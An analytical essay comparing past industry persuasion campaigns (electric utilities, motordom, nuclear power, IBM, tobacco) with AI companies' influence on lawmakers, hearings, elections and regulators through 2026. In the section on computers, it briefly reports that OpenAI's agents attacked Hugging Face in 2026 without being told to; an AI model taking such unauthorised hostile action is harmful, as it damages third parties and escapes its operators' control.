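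Nye puts NELA's direct spending at more than $10 million over more than a decade. Its members spent far more. The Federal Trade Commission found that local utilities spent over $25 million on public relations and advertising in 1927 alone, though some of that presumably paid for ordinary advertisements.

The campaign rarely mentioned farms. According to RSA's *Out of business*, General Electric considered 1.9 million farmers too poor to be potential customers in 1925, and fewer than 10 per cent of American farmers had electricity in the 1920s, compared with nearly 70 per cent in northern Europe. NELA also spread false figures. In 1926 it sent every member of Congress a pamphlet by E. A. Stewart, an engineer at the University of Minnesota, who wrote that he had found "no miracle of cheap electricity" on Ontario's farms, which bought public power. Ontario farmers paid about 40 per cent of what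 American farmers paid. NELA had sponsored the research and paid the printer, but its name did not appear on the pamphlet.

The Senate ordered an inquiry, and the FTC began seven years of hearings in 1928. By the FTC's count, the hearings produced 96 volumes. In May 1931 the New York Times ran five front-page headlines about the utilities' ties to newspapers. The business empire of Samuel Insull, once Edison's aide and by then the best-known man in the industry, collapsed in 1932. Time called electric power the "prime bad boy of U. S. industry". The companies replaced NELA with the Edison Electric Institute in 1933. In 1935 Congress passed a law to control the holding companies that owned most utilities, though the FTC links that law mainly to its findings about the companies' finances.

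Writers disagree about whether the campaign worked. History News Network's *Indoctrination in Schools?* describes it as a spectacular failure that made NELA a symbol of capitalism out of control. DeSmog's reviewer thinks it changed history, because private ownership had been fairly rare before and 72 per cent of American customers had a private supplier in 2017. That can't be quite right, since by the reviewer's own figure NELA's members already produced nine-tenths of the electricity. They kept their power stations, though they lost their reputation and much of their freedom from regulation.

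Nye's lesson is that an industry can gain by hiding the source of its message. Readers discount a paid advertisement but trust a letter from a neighbour, so NELA benefited from getting the neighbour to sign. AI companies are also interested in schools, and in July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $23 million for an academy, run with the American Federation of Teachers, that trains teachers to use AI. The companies have an interest in what the teachers learn, but they announced the money, so parents can take that interest into account.

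### Who belongs in the street

The motor industry had to overturn a custom that most people supported. Before 1920 Americans crossed city streets wherever they liked and let their children play in them. *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, by the historian Peter Norton, shows that the law was largely on their side. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule requiring pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Two years later a New York judge said that driving was a privilege the state could restrict or withdraw.

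Cars killed about 200,000 Americans during the 1920s, and many people wanted restrictions. In 1923 about 42,000 Cincinnati residents signed a petition to require a device on every car that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Local motor interests campaigned hard against the measure, and voters rejected it. Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his friends that bad publicity about accidents could bring "almost unbearable restrictions". He wanted to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles.

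Car makers, dealers and motoring clubs, who came to call themselves "motordom", worked on laws, manners and road engineering at the same time. Their best-known tool was the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was somebody too rustic to know how to cross a city street. In an article on the word, Norton writes that it was obscure slang until motordom introduced it to millions. Pedestrians already called reckless drivers "joy riders", but they had no national organisation to spread the insult.

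The clubs also helped to enforce the new manners. ITS International's *Walk, don't walk* describes how the Auto Club of Southern California got the Los Angeles police to issue a "no jaywalking" order in 1923, and supplied 60 signs for a downtown street. A 1925 city ordinance gave vehicles precedence. A national safety conference based a model law on it in 1927–28, and other places copied that law. By 1930, Norton told the University of Virginia (2006), most people agreed, "readily or grudgingly", that streets were mainly for motor traffic.

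The Chicago fair of 1933 had told people to conform to technology, but at the New York World's Fair of 1939 General Motors advertised a country rebuilt for cars as a place where they might want to live. Millions of visitors to its Futurama exhibit rode in moving armchairs above a huge model of the America of 1960, designed by Norman Bel Geddes. Fourteen-lane motorways crossed the model, and radio control kept the cars a safe distance apart. Visitors left with a badge saying that they had seen the future.

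The exhibit didn't dwell on who would pay. The columnist Walter Lippmann remarked at the time that the company had spent a small fortune to convince Americans that private car-making needed public money for roads and cities. In 1956 Congress approved 41,000 miles of interstate highways, with the federal government paying 90 per cent of the cost. The model also left out the neighbourhoods that engineers would demolish to build the roads into cities.

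Later efforts have only partly undone this campaign. In 1959 protesters persuaded San Francisco to cancel most of its planned freeways, and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) moved some of the blame for traffic deaths from drivers to the design of cars. Since 2023 California has allowed police to stop people for jaywalking only when there is an immediate danger of a collision.

Norton argues that cars took over the street neither through natural evolution nor by the choice of a democratic majority. His case is strong for the street, but a similar argument about whether Americans chose to drive would be weaker. He says in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that a basic Model T cost about $300 by 1920, within reach of the workers who built it. Britain has never had a general law against jaywalking, and pedestrians there may still cross an ordinary road where they like, yet cars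 fill its streets too. So motordom's campaign probably did more to decide who gives way on American streets than whether Americans would drive.

AI companies are also asking people to give up a right they thought they had. Many writers and artists assumed that a company needed permission to copy their work. Developers argue that they may lawfully train models on it without permission, and some of their supporters call the objectors Luddites. In the 1920s, pedestrians had custom, newspapers and many judges on their side, but they still lost their claim to the streets after the car industry and its allies rewrote the ordinances.

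### Atoms for Peace and "too cheap to meter"

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The American government followed the speech with travelling exhibitions and research reactors for its allies, and in 1957 Walt Disney broadcast the television film *Our Friend the Atom*. That year Congress agreed to pay up to $500 million in damages after a reactor accident, because private insurers would cover only a small part of the risk.

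Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the campaign's most famous promise. In September 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected the children to know famine only as history and to live much longer than his generation.

Supporters of nuclear power have argued for decades that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. Strauss championed a secret AEC fusion programme that he couldn't mention publicly. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, made the fullest case for this reading in 1980, citing Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer.

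In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, reports finding no evidence in Strauss's papers that the forecast was about fusion. The staff suggestions for the speech were about the AEC's civilian reactors, and the speech itself dealt with fission. A few days later, reporters on a radio programme asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the forecast and said he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. Wellock concludes that Strauss was probably predicting cheap fission power.

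Wellock also thinks that Strauss was speaking for himself. Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions, but that he would make a few as a private person. The power companies disliked his prediction that electricity would be too cheap to meter. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free and a company stopped metering, it would still have to charge a flat fee to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff.

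The promise left out the cost of building reactors, the largest cost of all. The 75 American reactors on which work began between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the public more hostile to nuclear power. Atoms for Peace also left out how easily countries could divert civilian nuclear aid to other uses. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor from Canada that used American heavy water.

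Critics point out that the AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, so every strict rule hurt the industry the agency was supposed to build up. Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Donald Hintz, the chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, complained in 2003 that Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" had "plagued" the industry from its early days. The Atlantic Council notes that much of the rest of Strauss's forecast had come true by 2018, but hardly anybody quotes those parts.

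Sam Altman borrowed the phrase in a June 2025 essay, writing that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". He has better evidence than Strauss did. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the price of using a model as capable as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cost of reactors, by contrast, rose as utilities built more of them. But the AI Index figure is for a fixed level of capability, and customers who want the newest models still pay for them. Developers usually charge by the token, a unit of a few letters, so use is still metered.

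### Reassurance about the "electronic brain"

Computer makers had the opposite problem from Strauss, because the public overestimated their machines. The US Army announced ENIAC, one of the first large electronic computers, in February 1946. Martin's *ENIAC* (1995) treats the press conference as a turning point in how the public saw computers. The consultant Edmund Berkeley titled his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. Ensmenger's *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (2010) reports that Time asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman, and that Collier's later asked whether a mechanical brain could replace its readers. Fortune expected "office robots" to eliminate people from offices.

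IBM had encouraged some of this awe. *How Steve Jobs and Thomas Watson Sr. Sold AI to the Public* (2018) describes how the company's head, Thomas Watson Sr., told his engineers in 1947 to take apart a giant new calculator and rebuild it in the lobby of IBM's New York headquarters, where anyone could see it. By the early 1950s the company was trying to calm people down. According to Penn State's report on the research of Charles Yood, a historian of science, the whole industry had to run a public relations campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs.

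Watson's son Thomas Watson Jr., who succeeded him as head of IBM, gave the positive version in Time's *The Brain Builders*. He said that machines would take over "slow and laborious human drudgery", and the magazine added that this would free people for creative thought. IBM also helped to make the 1957 romantic comedy *Desk Set*, supplying the machines, the operators and the training. Katharine Hepburn plays a librarian who suspects that a computer called EMERAC, or "Emmy", will replace her. It turns out to be a limited assistant that malfunctions when somebody types "Curfew" for "Corfu", and she repairs it with a hairpin. The designers Charles and Ray Eames made *The Information Machine* for IBM to show at the 1958 Brussels exposition. Schuldenfrei, in *1957–1964 Exchange*, credits the film with shifting the company's publicity away from its products. The Eameses presented computers as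 tools for problems that needed many calculations.

IBM's most lasting argument was that computers can do only what people tell them to. Histories of AI date its use of this argument to about 1960. Shareholders had asked why IBM was paying for research on games, and its sales staff reported that talk of thinking machines frightened customers. An internal report recommended ending broad support for AI research, and IBM began to repeat that its machines only followed instructions.

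The line was true in a narrow sense, because a person had written every program. But it suggested that the programmer always knew what the machine would do. Arthur Samuel, one of IBM's own researchers, had already shown otherwise with a draughts program that improved by playing and learned to beat him. Alan Turing had answered the same argument in 1950, writing that machines frequently took him by surprise.

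*Desk Set* also leaves out the story of the payroll clerks. Ensmenger notes that the network in the film has put a second EMERAC in their department, where no one like Katharine Hepburn's character defends them. Yet IBM was broadly right about jobs at the time. Ensmenger writes that, apart from a few occupations, companies did not replace workers with computers on a large scale in the 1950s and early 1960s. Much of the resistance to computers came from managers, who saw that the machines could shift power within a firm.

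Computer makers ran into trouble because they had oversold what computers could do for management. By 1970 American firms had installed more than 74,000 computers, up from about 5,400 ten years earlier. In 1968 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that most companies' computer projects were in trouble. In another survey, only half of the corporate users were sure their investment had paid off. A 1969 Fortune article described businesses "waking up to the fact that they were oversold".

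Yood draws the mild lesson that companies should expect and prepare for people's fears. Ensmenger's evidence supports a sharper one, that while the public argued about mass unemployment, control of information at work was shifting with less public attention.

AI companies have largely taken the opposite approach to IBM's. They present their systems as colleagues and discoverers, and some of their leaders predict large job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. AI companies also can't easily say that their machines do only what people tell them, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 without being told to.

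### Tobacco and the manufacture of doubt

In 1950 large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking with lung cancer, and in 1953 researchers reported that tar painted on the skin of mice caused tumours. That December the heads of most of the big American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, said their customers' health was a responsibility above every other consideration, and promised to pay for research.

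They kept that last promise, but much of the roughly $300 million their research body spent over four decades went to studies that had little to do with whether cigarettes caused cancer. The spending also let the industry say that scientists were still working on the question. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a memo explaining the strategy.

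The tobacco companies left out what their own staff had told them. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research for the company in 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ten years later, Brown & Williamson's lawyer wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

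Government scientists weakened the tobacco industry's campaign to deceive the public about smoking, and the release of internal company documents ended it. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 1994 an anonymous source sent thousands of Brown & Williamson's internal papers to a professor. In 1998 the industry agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years, close its research body and publish millions of pages of its documents. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. The proportion of American adults who smoke has fallen from 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent.

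Oreskes and Conway drew the best-known lesson in an earlier book, *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). A company can delay regulation without winning the scientific argument, as long as the public believes that scientists still disagree.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are among those who compare AI companies with tobacco companies. They listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles published around four events: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) reported the work as evidence that AI companies had borrowed the tobacco industry's techniques.

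The findings support a weaker comparison than the one in that headline. The most common patterns were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law in areas such as privacy and copyright. Neither involves denying a harm that the company knows about. Arguments against red tape are closer to what NELA told people in the 1920s. The researchers also use the tobacco comparison partly to suggest remedies, such as binding rules for contact between officials and industry. They chose articles from moments when reporters were already watching AI policy, so their count can't show how common such influence is at other times. One of them, Zeerak Talat, told Holyrood that they couldn't draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

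The main difference is in what the companies say about danger.

| | Tobacco companies, 1954 to the 1990s | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The worst alleged harm | Denied that anyone had proved it | Their leaders have warned of it publicly |
| Their own evidence | Hidden, and often in agreement with outside scientists | Partly published; the companies choose which parts |
| Outside research | Paid for it, and steered much of it away from the question | Pay for a good deal of it, and employ many of the researchers |
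| How certain the science was | Strong by the mid-1950s | Strong for some present harms, disputed for the worst future ones |

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No tobacco executive of the 1950s signed anything similar about cigarettes. Several AI companies warn of the largest danger from their product, whereas applying the tobacco model directly would lead one to expect them to deny that it could be dangerous.

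The tobacco comparison works better for harms that the companies mention less, such as those to vulnerable users or to the workers who label their data. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had rushed the model out despite safety concerns, and OpenAI denied responsibility. If a court case produces a document in which a company's staff described a harm its spokespeople were denying, the comparison will fit that harm well. Secrecy makes such documents harder to find. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their shares. Altman apologised, and the company dropped the terms.

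Research funding is another fair point of comparison. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles about passive smoking. Of the reviewers with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was harmless, against 13 per cent of the others. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), compared tobacco funding with that of large technology companies. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could establish, at four leading universities, had taken money from such companies. This shows that the funding is common, but not that it changes what researchers find. Testing that would require comparing the findings of AI researchers with and without industry ties, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking.

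### Campaigns and outcomes

In these cases, a big campaign did not always get an industry what it wanted, and it was not always a sign of a bad product. Electricity did most of what the utilities said it would, so a person in 1926 had good reason to want it, even if they should not have believed the pamphlet about Ontario. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and about two-thirds in 1930. NELA was wrong about who could supply the rest. Oreskes (2023) points out that the government succeeded where markets had failed millions of people, and that farmers were no less free as a result. Federal loans to farmers' cooperatives began in 1935, and by the mid-1950s more than 90 per cent of farms had power.

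A president, a government agency and Walt Disney promoted nuclear power in the United States, where it still supplies only about a fifth of the electricity. The French government, which owned the country's electricity company, began a much larger programme in 1974, and reactors now supply about two-thirds of the country's electricity. France had little domestic oil or gas, and it ordered many reactors of similar design. Those conditions probably mattered more than slogans did.

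These five cases are also a poor sample. Historians know so much about the utilities and the tobacco companies because a Senate resolution and a series of lawsuits made their papers public. Investigators usually go after companies they already suspect, and industries that persuaded people honestly, or hid things successfully, left no such archive. AI companies still keep most of the equivalent papers private, though leaks and lawsuits have released some, such as Altman's 2015 email to Musk.

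## Industry influence on how lawmakers understand AI

American electric utilities campaigned in schools in the 1920s to win over future taxpayers. Critics of the AI industry think its companies could benefit in a similar way by shaping how lawmakers understand AI. A senator who already thinks about AI in the companies' terms won't propose many of the laws that the companies would otherwise have to fight.

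Narrative capture occurs when officials, journalists or the public come to reason about a technology using its industry's account of it, so that they no longer consider rival accounts. People often confuse it with other kinds of influence.

| | What happens to the licence |
|---|---|
| Lobbying | A company's representatives meet senators and ask them to drop the idea |
| Honest persuasion | The company gives evidence that licences would fail, and the senators check it with people who disagree and change their minds |
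| Regulatory capture | Congress passes the law, but the licensing agency serves the companies and approves whatever they submit |
| Narrative capture | No senator proposes a licence, because they all assume that nobody can restrain AI |

Regulatory capture is a possible result of lobbying, which often fails. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term only when industry influence brings about a policy that goes against the public interest. A law that companies wanted doesn't count if it benefits everybody, and neither does a bad law that politicians came up with by themselves. Narrative capture can happen long before there is any policy to judge.

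Officials would show signs of industry influence if they adopted the industry's terms, repeated its claims without the qualifications, or stopped considering options it dislikes. Each can also happen for innocent reasons. A term may be useful, a politician may shorten a claim to save time, and an option may really be bad. Researchers therefore also have to show that officials got the idea from the industry, which is hard because companies and politicians can easily arrive at the same convenient belief separately.

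### What senators repeated

From May 2023 to September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the 15 hours of testimony. She sorted passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. She chose early hearings because, as the political theorist Langdon Winner argued, people have the most freedom to shape a technology before they have invested in it.

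Leach found three shared beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. In her view, the promised benefits make present harms seem worth accepting, talk of inevitability makes a pause seem pointless, and comparisons with China make strict regulation seem un-American.

Her argument depends partly on who testified, but her figures conflict. She writes that 21 people testified, and her appendix lists 21 names, but she later writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". Eight of the 21 worked for technology companies at the time, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. She labels three researchers as partly industry, which makes 11. Adding two people who had left the industry makes 13, or 62 per cent, about the same share as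 ten out of sixteen.

But the 13 include some of the industry's critics. Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, and William Saunders had left OpenAI and testified to warn senators about it. Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is therefore too strong for the six hearings together. It fits the first three better, because five of their nine witnesses were company executives. No trade union or consumer group testified at any of the six.

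Leach's best evidence that senators dropped qualifications comes from remarks about curing cancer. In May 2023 Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing, in July, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that warning. Leach treats remarks by Senator Dick Durbin as a parallel case, but Durbin kept the qualification, since he spoke of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do.

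The largest claim about benefits came from outside the companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He had signed the March 2023 pause letter, so he was not simply repeating the industry's position.

The evidence that lawmakers got the idea of AI's inevitability from industry is weaker. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, as saying that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, four months before Dally spoke at the third, so he can't have got it from Dally. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," at a hearing where two of the three witnesses had signed the letter asking for one. Leach concludes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider slowing AI down or limiting the companies'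 power.

Yet about six weeks later Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan to require companies to get a licence for models as advanced as GPT-4. Congress didn't enact it, but the two would have had no reason to write it if they had thought AI was beyond control. Senators had also heard differing views from the industry. In May Altman had himself suggested licences, while IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses and no rules for the technology itself.

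Leach describes her quotations as representative, but she doesn't count how many senators held each belief or how often they expressed it. She also doesn't compare the hearings with what the same senators had said before. This comparison matters most for their views on China, which American politicians had plenty of reasons of their own to worry about. Leach firmly believes that AI models only copy patterns and will never live up to the hype. Some of what she calls misunderstanding has held up well, including Altman's hope that AI would help to make discoveries.

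### The case against regulation

Birhane and colleagues looked at many more sources than Leach did, but in less detail. They counted 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles and recorded the arguments that, in their view, served to justify that influence. They found at least one such argument in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by arguments about red tape (15), the national interest, and competitiveness (12).

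One of the patterns the team identified, "government adopting industry framing", is close to narrative capture. Officials repeat or consider only the positions industry favours, and ignore or dismiss others. This pattern appeared most often alongside the competitiveness argument, in eight articles.

The totals combine two very different sets of articles. The researchers drew 25 at random from a collection of 100, deliberately focused on regulation and capture, that they had shared with one another in a private forum. For the other 75, they started with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by words in the title, and sampled from the 181 that seemed relevant.

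| Share of articles that mention | 25 from the team's collection | 75 from Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to companies, or the reverse | 24% | 5% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Regulation stifling innovation | 24% | 13% |

The Reuters column is the better guide to ordinary news coverage, though it still reflects what one agency chose to report around major negotiations and summits. The 3 per cent figure for lobbying doesn't show that companies rarely lobbied, because lobbyists prefer to work away from reporters. The team found at least one pattern of influence in all but 11 of the Reuters articles, but many of the patterns are things companies do, such as lobbying and advertising. An article can contain several of them even if officials ignored the company.

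The labels also depended heavily on judgment. Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is a strict test when an article can have several of 27 patterns, but complete disagreement on about a third of the articles is a lot for people who had helped to write the definitions. The pairs then discussed each case and dropped any pattern that either reader thought unsupported. This corrected simple oversights, but it doesn't show that another team would also arrive at 249.

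Birhane and colleagues state that they don't try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their public summary goes further, presenting the work as showing the industry's "control of narrative and regulation". The study can show which arguments people use against regulation and roughly how often they appear in the news, but not whether the arguments worked.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with specialists in AI policy, including a current and a former congressional staff member, academics, and people at think tanks in the United States, Britain and the European Union. They excluded anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a table of channels of industry influence and asked which ones mattered.

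| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and influencing academics | 10 |
| Withholding information, or releasing only favourable examples | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the channel closest to narrative capture. Interviewees said companies told officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. A former congressional staff member said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. The company knows the details better, so the official tends to lose the argument, and groups without engineers can't take part.

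Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Economists who write about capture have traditionally worried instead that established companies will ask for strict rules to keep out new competitors, and critics made that charge against Altman's licensing proposal. The interviews are now nearly three years old, and showing interviewees a table of channels of influence may have prompted some of their answers. The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how well it works.

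Official documents since then make two of the most common arguments on Birhane and colleagues' list. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order aimed at state AI laws, President Trump begins by saying that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials praise his plan to remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". But Republicans were attacking onerous regulation long before OpenAI was founded, so the similar wording can't show who persuaded whom.

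### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence". He said the word "artificial" made it "sound fake and it is not fake". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and compared warnings about it to the "hoax" of climate change. A week later he signed an order that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence".

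According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but it covers exactly what American law already defines as AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The only consultation mentioned in the order was a poll on Trump's social network, in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

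Trump posted a page signed by him and six technology leaders, including Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes what the executives signed as an accord separate from the order, which followed a White House summit. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Deadline, which called the accord a "morally binding" pact to self-regulate. It also quotes Politico, which presented the new name as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to restrain it.

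With the order, the government seems to have adopted the AI industry's most flattering word, "superintelligence". Companies had already put the word in their plans, as Meta did when it opened Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, but they meant AI far beyond human ability. The order's definition also covers a spam filter. This makes some arguments harder to have, because someone who wants an international halt to superintelligence but doesn't object to today's chatbots now seems, in official language, to be asking for a halt to all AI.

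The evidence that the industry supplied the idea is weak, though. Trump gave his own reason for it, and Walker found it unclear whether Trump meant to refer to the existing concept. Trump also rejected a large part of what AI companies tell the public, because he repeated the promise of AI but left out the warnings of disaster, some of which came from the companies' own researchers. He did drop the industry's qualifications, but some in the industry would have preferred him to keep them.

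### Money in the 2026 midterms

Companies can also try to change who makes the laws. In the United States, they can fund super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the cryptocurrency and AI industries' combined spending on the November 2026 midterms at $250 million. The side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called. In those twelve races, the committees spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

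*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that money to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Crypto also funded the most expensive defeat, a $64 million attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio. White warns against trusting the win rates that such committees advertise. Fairshake, the largest crypto committee, claimed a rate of about 92 per cent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

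The AI industry was also divided. Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, opposed strict regulation. The other main network, Public First, supported more regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to the organisation behind it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost in June. Some advertisements against him attacked his old job at Palantir, which sells software to immigration authorities, and had little to do with AI.

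*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis, reports that the AI committees changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still held $34 million. It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI committees backed lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it had an interest in describing them that way.

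Spending of this kind can work without changing anybody's beliefs about AI. A legislator who drops a bill for fear of $20 million in attack advertisements still knows that the bill was possible. White thinks that much of these committees' power in Congress comes from such fear, and that the defeats have reduced it. Bores told The Intercept that the money spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is roughly the opposite of making rival views drop out of the debate. But the industry did beat him, and other state legislators will have noticed.

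### The Pentagon and the FTC

In 2026 two federal agencies acted against the AI industry's largest companies, which would be rare if the industry had captured the government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, The Next Web reported in October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

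*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the appeals ruling. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

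The case is strong evidence against regulatory capture by Anthropic, but weaker evidence against narrative capture. The Pentagon held that AI matters so much to national security that a supplier must not limit its use. This is the industry's national-interest argument, used against a company that wanted restrictions. Four days after Anthropic lost in court, Amodei's signature appeared beside Trump's on the page about superintelligence.

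The FTC's investigation fits the capture thesis less well. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

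The FTC is using its ordinary powers and treating an AI model much as it would a faulty scanner, as a product whose seller is responsible for it. Whether a company told its customers the truth has little to do with the race with China or the promise of curing cancer. The investigation may lead to nothing, or to a settlement as small as those the agency has reached with less prominent firms. But it shows that a rival way of thinking about AI still has power in Washington, only weeks after the president promised not to restrict the technology.

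### Expertise and remedies

Lawmakers have good reason to listen to AI companies. The companies have the strongest models, often months before anyone else can test them, and they know how the systems fail. Wei and colleagues call industry participation essential to making policy, and point out that companies may sincerely want workable rules because badly designed ones hurt their business. One interviewee recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government officials who had worked on cybercrime. The former officials gave both "genuinely helpful information" and "things that fit the company's goals", and a committee without its own specialists would have had trouble telling the two apart.

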